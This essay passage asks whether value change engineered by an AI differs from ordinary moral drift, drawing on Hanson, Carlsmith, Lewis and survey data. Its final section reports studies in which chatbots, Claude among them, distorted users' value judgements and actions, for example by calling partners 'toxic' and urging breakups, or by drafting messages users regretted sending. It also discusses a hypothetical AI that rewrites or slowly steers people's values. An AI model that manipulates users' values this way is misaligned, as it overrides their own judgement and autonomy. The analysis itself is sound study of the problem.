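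In a debate that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson lists changes that would upset our ancestors. We no longer worship their gods or honour family lineages, we talk back to authority, and we care more about romance and less about devotion to family. His opponent, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks that an ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock and, on reflection, endorse most modern values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson doubts that reflection plays much part in such changes. He thinks that argument seldom changes values and that people mostly go along with the world as it changes around them.

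In another debate, with the AI researcher Katja Grace, Hanson asks how specific we should be about what we want to preserve. Someone who loves a song might not mind losing it if people still had hip hop, or losing hip hop if they still had music, or even losing music if they had something equally complex and expressive. He sees no principled place to stop generalizing. This is a problem for anyone who wants humanity's morality to last, because people in the moral version still have a strong sense of right and wrong, so in a sufficiently abstract sense they have kept their morality. But we can usually tell when a description has become too abstract to include what we cared about. For example, if we want people to mind each other's pain, a population that minds late dinners instead has not kept what we wanted to preserve.

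Carlsmith replies to Hanson directly in another essay. He argues that we can be glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values without concluding that we shouldn't try to fix those of our descendants. Later approval is as weak a guide here as it was with the vampires, since descendants who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad of their values too. A better test is whether the Greeks would, on reflection, be glad that they didn't keep our values closer to theirs. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preserving it for ever would have defeated his own deeper aims. But if the Greeks would have remained horrified by our values however long they reflected, their example gives us no reason to relax about our own descendants.

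Hanson's argument could equally show that ordinary change is more dangerous than we thought, so it doesn't establish that rewriting is harmless. Hanson himself now worries about ordinary change. He connects cultural drift with falling fertility, and expects a shrinking population to halt innovation. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he considers whether replacing people with digital minds would help, and notes that their cultures might drift too.

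But he does undermine one simple reason for saying that the rewriting ended humanity, which is that it changed people's values so much. If a large enough change in values ended humanity, humanity might have ended several times since the invention of farming, and we wouldn't be the people our distant ancestors hoped would carry on. Most of us think humanity survived those changes. Anyone who thinks it wouldn't survive the rewriting has to point to something besides the size of the change.

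### What surveys show

Public opinion on particular moral questions can change within a lifetime. Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent in 2021. Support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2023. This rise was too fast to come only from young people replacing old ones, so many adults must have changed their minds.

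Broader priorities change more slowly. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart studied surveys in six western European countries that asked people to choose between national goals. In 1970, among people over 65, those who put order and stable prices first outnumbered those who put free speech and a greater say in government first by more than ten to one. Among the youngest adults, the two groups were similar in size. Later surveys suggested that each generation largely kept its outlook as it aged, so societies changed mainly as older people died and younger people replaced them.

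Despite these differences, people agree on a good deal. The psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that teachers in 56 countries and students in 54 ranked general values in much the same order. They consistently placed benevolence, meaning concern for the welfare of people close to them, among the most important values and power among the least. This suggests that people can change their views about who may marry and still believe that other people's welfare matters. Campaigners for same-sex marriage often appealed to love and fairness, which their opponents also valued.

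Lewis allows for this kind of change. He compares a great poet, who alters a language out of love for it, with a theorist who wants to reform it for commercial convenience. He thinks moral reformers should work like the poet, by showing that one accepted rule conflicts with a deeper one. In the moral version, the AI worked like the theorist, except that it didn't have to persuade anybody.

The surveys can't refute Hanson's argument, which is about thousands of years, because none of them goes back even a century. A society that left unwanted babies to die or enjoyed public executions may have ranked benevolence highly but applied it to very few people. But if so, the later change was at least partly an extension of a concern people already had.

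### How far do people agree now?

Even people alive at the same time may not share enough values for humanity to have a single set to lose. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that leaving out just one part of what humans care about could make the future worthless. For example, beings who never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever. The reasoning is that two goals can lead to similar results in ordinary situations but very different ones when someone pursues either to an extreme.

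Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also apply between humans. Some of his friends would be content with a future in which people had wonderful experiences inside machines, a future Yudkowsky counts as a disaster. Two utilitarians may both give to charity, but the one who wants to maximise happiness might fill the universe with bliss, while the one who wants only to minimise suffering might prefer it empty. By a strict enough standard, each of us would ruin the future from everyone else's point of view. Even your later self might ruin it by your present values, if reading a book or falling in love had changed those values slightly.

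Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks it shows that alignment is partly about power. People with different values live together because they share some norms and because nobody can impose their wishes on everyone else. A commenter on the essay added that if mere differences in values were dangerous, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since each newcomer wants slightly different things.

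Humanity is therefore unlikely to depend on everybody sharing a precise set of values. It has always included saints, egoists and people who would plug themselves into pleasure machines. Unlike nearly every earlier population, the million in the moral version do not include many people who mind when others suffer. They also lack the balance of power that let such people argue with the rest, but so do the million whose values the AI has left alone.

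### Who can change it back?

The table compares ordinary change with two ways an AI could change a population's values.

| | Ordinary change | Overnight rewriting | Slow steering by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually decades or centuries | One night | As slow as the AI likes |
| Sources | Many people, institutions and accidents | One | One, perhaps acting through many people |
| Argument | Often a weak cause, but people can argue about the result | Plays no part | The AI can choose which arguments people hear |
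| Reversal | Later people can try | Only if the AI allows it | Only if the AI allows it |

Speed is a less reliable way to tell these cases apart than it seems. Views on same-sex marriage changed quickly, but people on both sides could see the change and say what they thought of it. An AI that changed people's values slowly might go unnoticed.

The number of sources shaping people's values matters because, when there are many, no single one controls the result. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that states should grow. Parents, priests, employers and foreign enemies pulled people in different directions, so some people usually still held the older view or a third one, even after a conquest.

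If Hanson is right that argument rarely drives moral change, we can't distinguish engineered change from ordinary change by saying its causes are less rational. But people can still examine values they acquired for bad reasons. A man who inherits his contempt for foreigners from his village may meet some foreigners and reconsider it. The people in the moral version could do this only if the AI had left them sensitive to moral reasons and let them act on their conclusions.

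Whether later people can reverse a change may matter most. *Value lock-in* means that one set of values governs the future so firmly that nobody can replace it. Lewis described something similar when he imagined one age dominating all those after it. Lock-in and rewriting can each happen without the other. If the AI permanently shielded the million people it never altered from new ideas, they would keep their horror of cruelty but lose the ability to discover their own mistakes, as earlier people discovered that slavery was wrong. The rewritten million might recover if their descendants were free to reconsider.

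Human beings could also cause lock-in. Hanson fears that they will coordinate to stop their descendants from changing, never settle other stars, and slowly decay. Carlsmith thinks that the future may need some steering, because blind nature also produced smallpox and dementia, but that civilisation should become much wiser before it makes irrevocable choices. One commenter on his essay about Lewis suggested a rule that each generation may revoke the values of the one before but may not stop the next from doing the same. This rule doesn't specify how much people may influence their children, but it would forbid the AI's custody of either million, since in both cases only the AI can decide whether anything changes.

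### Chatbots and their users

Researchers have started to measure how existing AI systems affect people's judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for three kinds of harm: inaccurate beliefs about reality, value judgements that don't reflect the person's own values, and actions that go against those values. For example, someone who thinks a forest matters might, under subtle pressure during a chat, come to put economic needs first.

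People's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They had another AI model rate each relevant conversation from none to severe. A conversation was severe for values if the user systematically handed their moral judgement over to the chatbot. In conversations rated moderate or severe, the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret. The table combines their results with ratios from Anthropic's published summary of the study.

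| Per 100,000 conversations | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 76 | 48 |
| Distorted value judgements | about 48 | none found |
| Distorted actions | about 17 | 18 |

Mild potential for each kind of harm was much more common, appearing in between one in 70 and one in 50 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

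In the severe cases involving values, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what the users wanted from a relationship. In some cases involving actions, users sent messages Claude had written and immediately regretted it. One summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

The failure to detect any change in value judgements is weak reassurance, because the method could find one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues compare such a change to losing oneself in a relationship and noticing only years later. They also found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, which fits Carroll and colleagues' worry about training models on people's ratings.

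Experiments can test for changes that users don't notice. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss a personal dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or to read a fixed AI-written answer to it. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values before and after. The paper reports that conversation temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report lasting effects in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Both results concern what people say they value, and a changed answer on a questionnaire is a much smaller change than no longer minding being beaten.

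Current chatbots are far from rewriting anyone the way the AI rewrites the million. Their users can close the window, ask a friend or try another company's model. Someone who regrets sending a message still has the values that make them regret it, whereas in the moral version the AI has replaced those values too.

Chatbots most resemble the Conditioners in that a few sources influence many people. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users when Sharma and colleagues wrote, so a slight tendency in one model can reach more people than any school or church. From the rates they found, they estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. They also suggest that small effects could build up as people act on judgements that aren't really their own and then live with the results. At the extreme, they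 write, people might become "substrates" through which AI lives, which they call, quoting another writer, "the death of our humanity".
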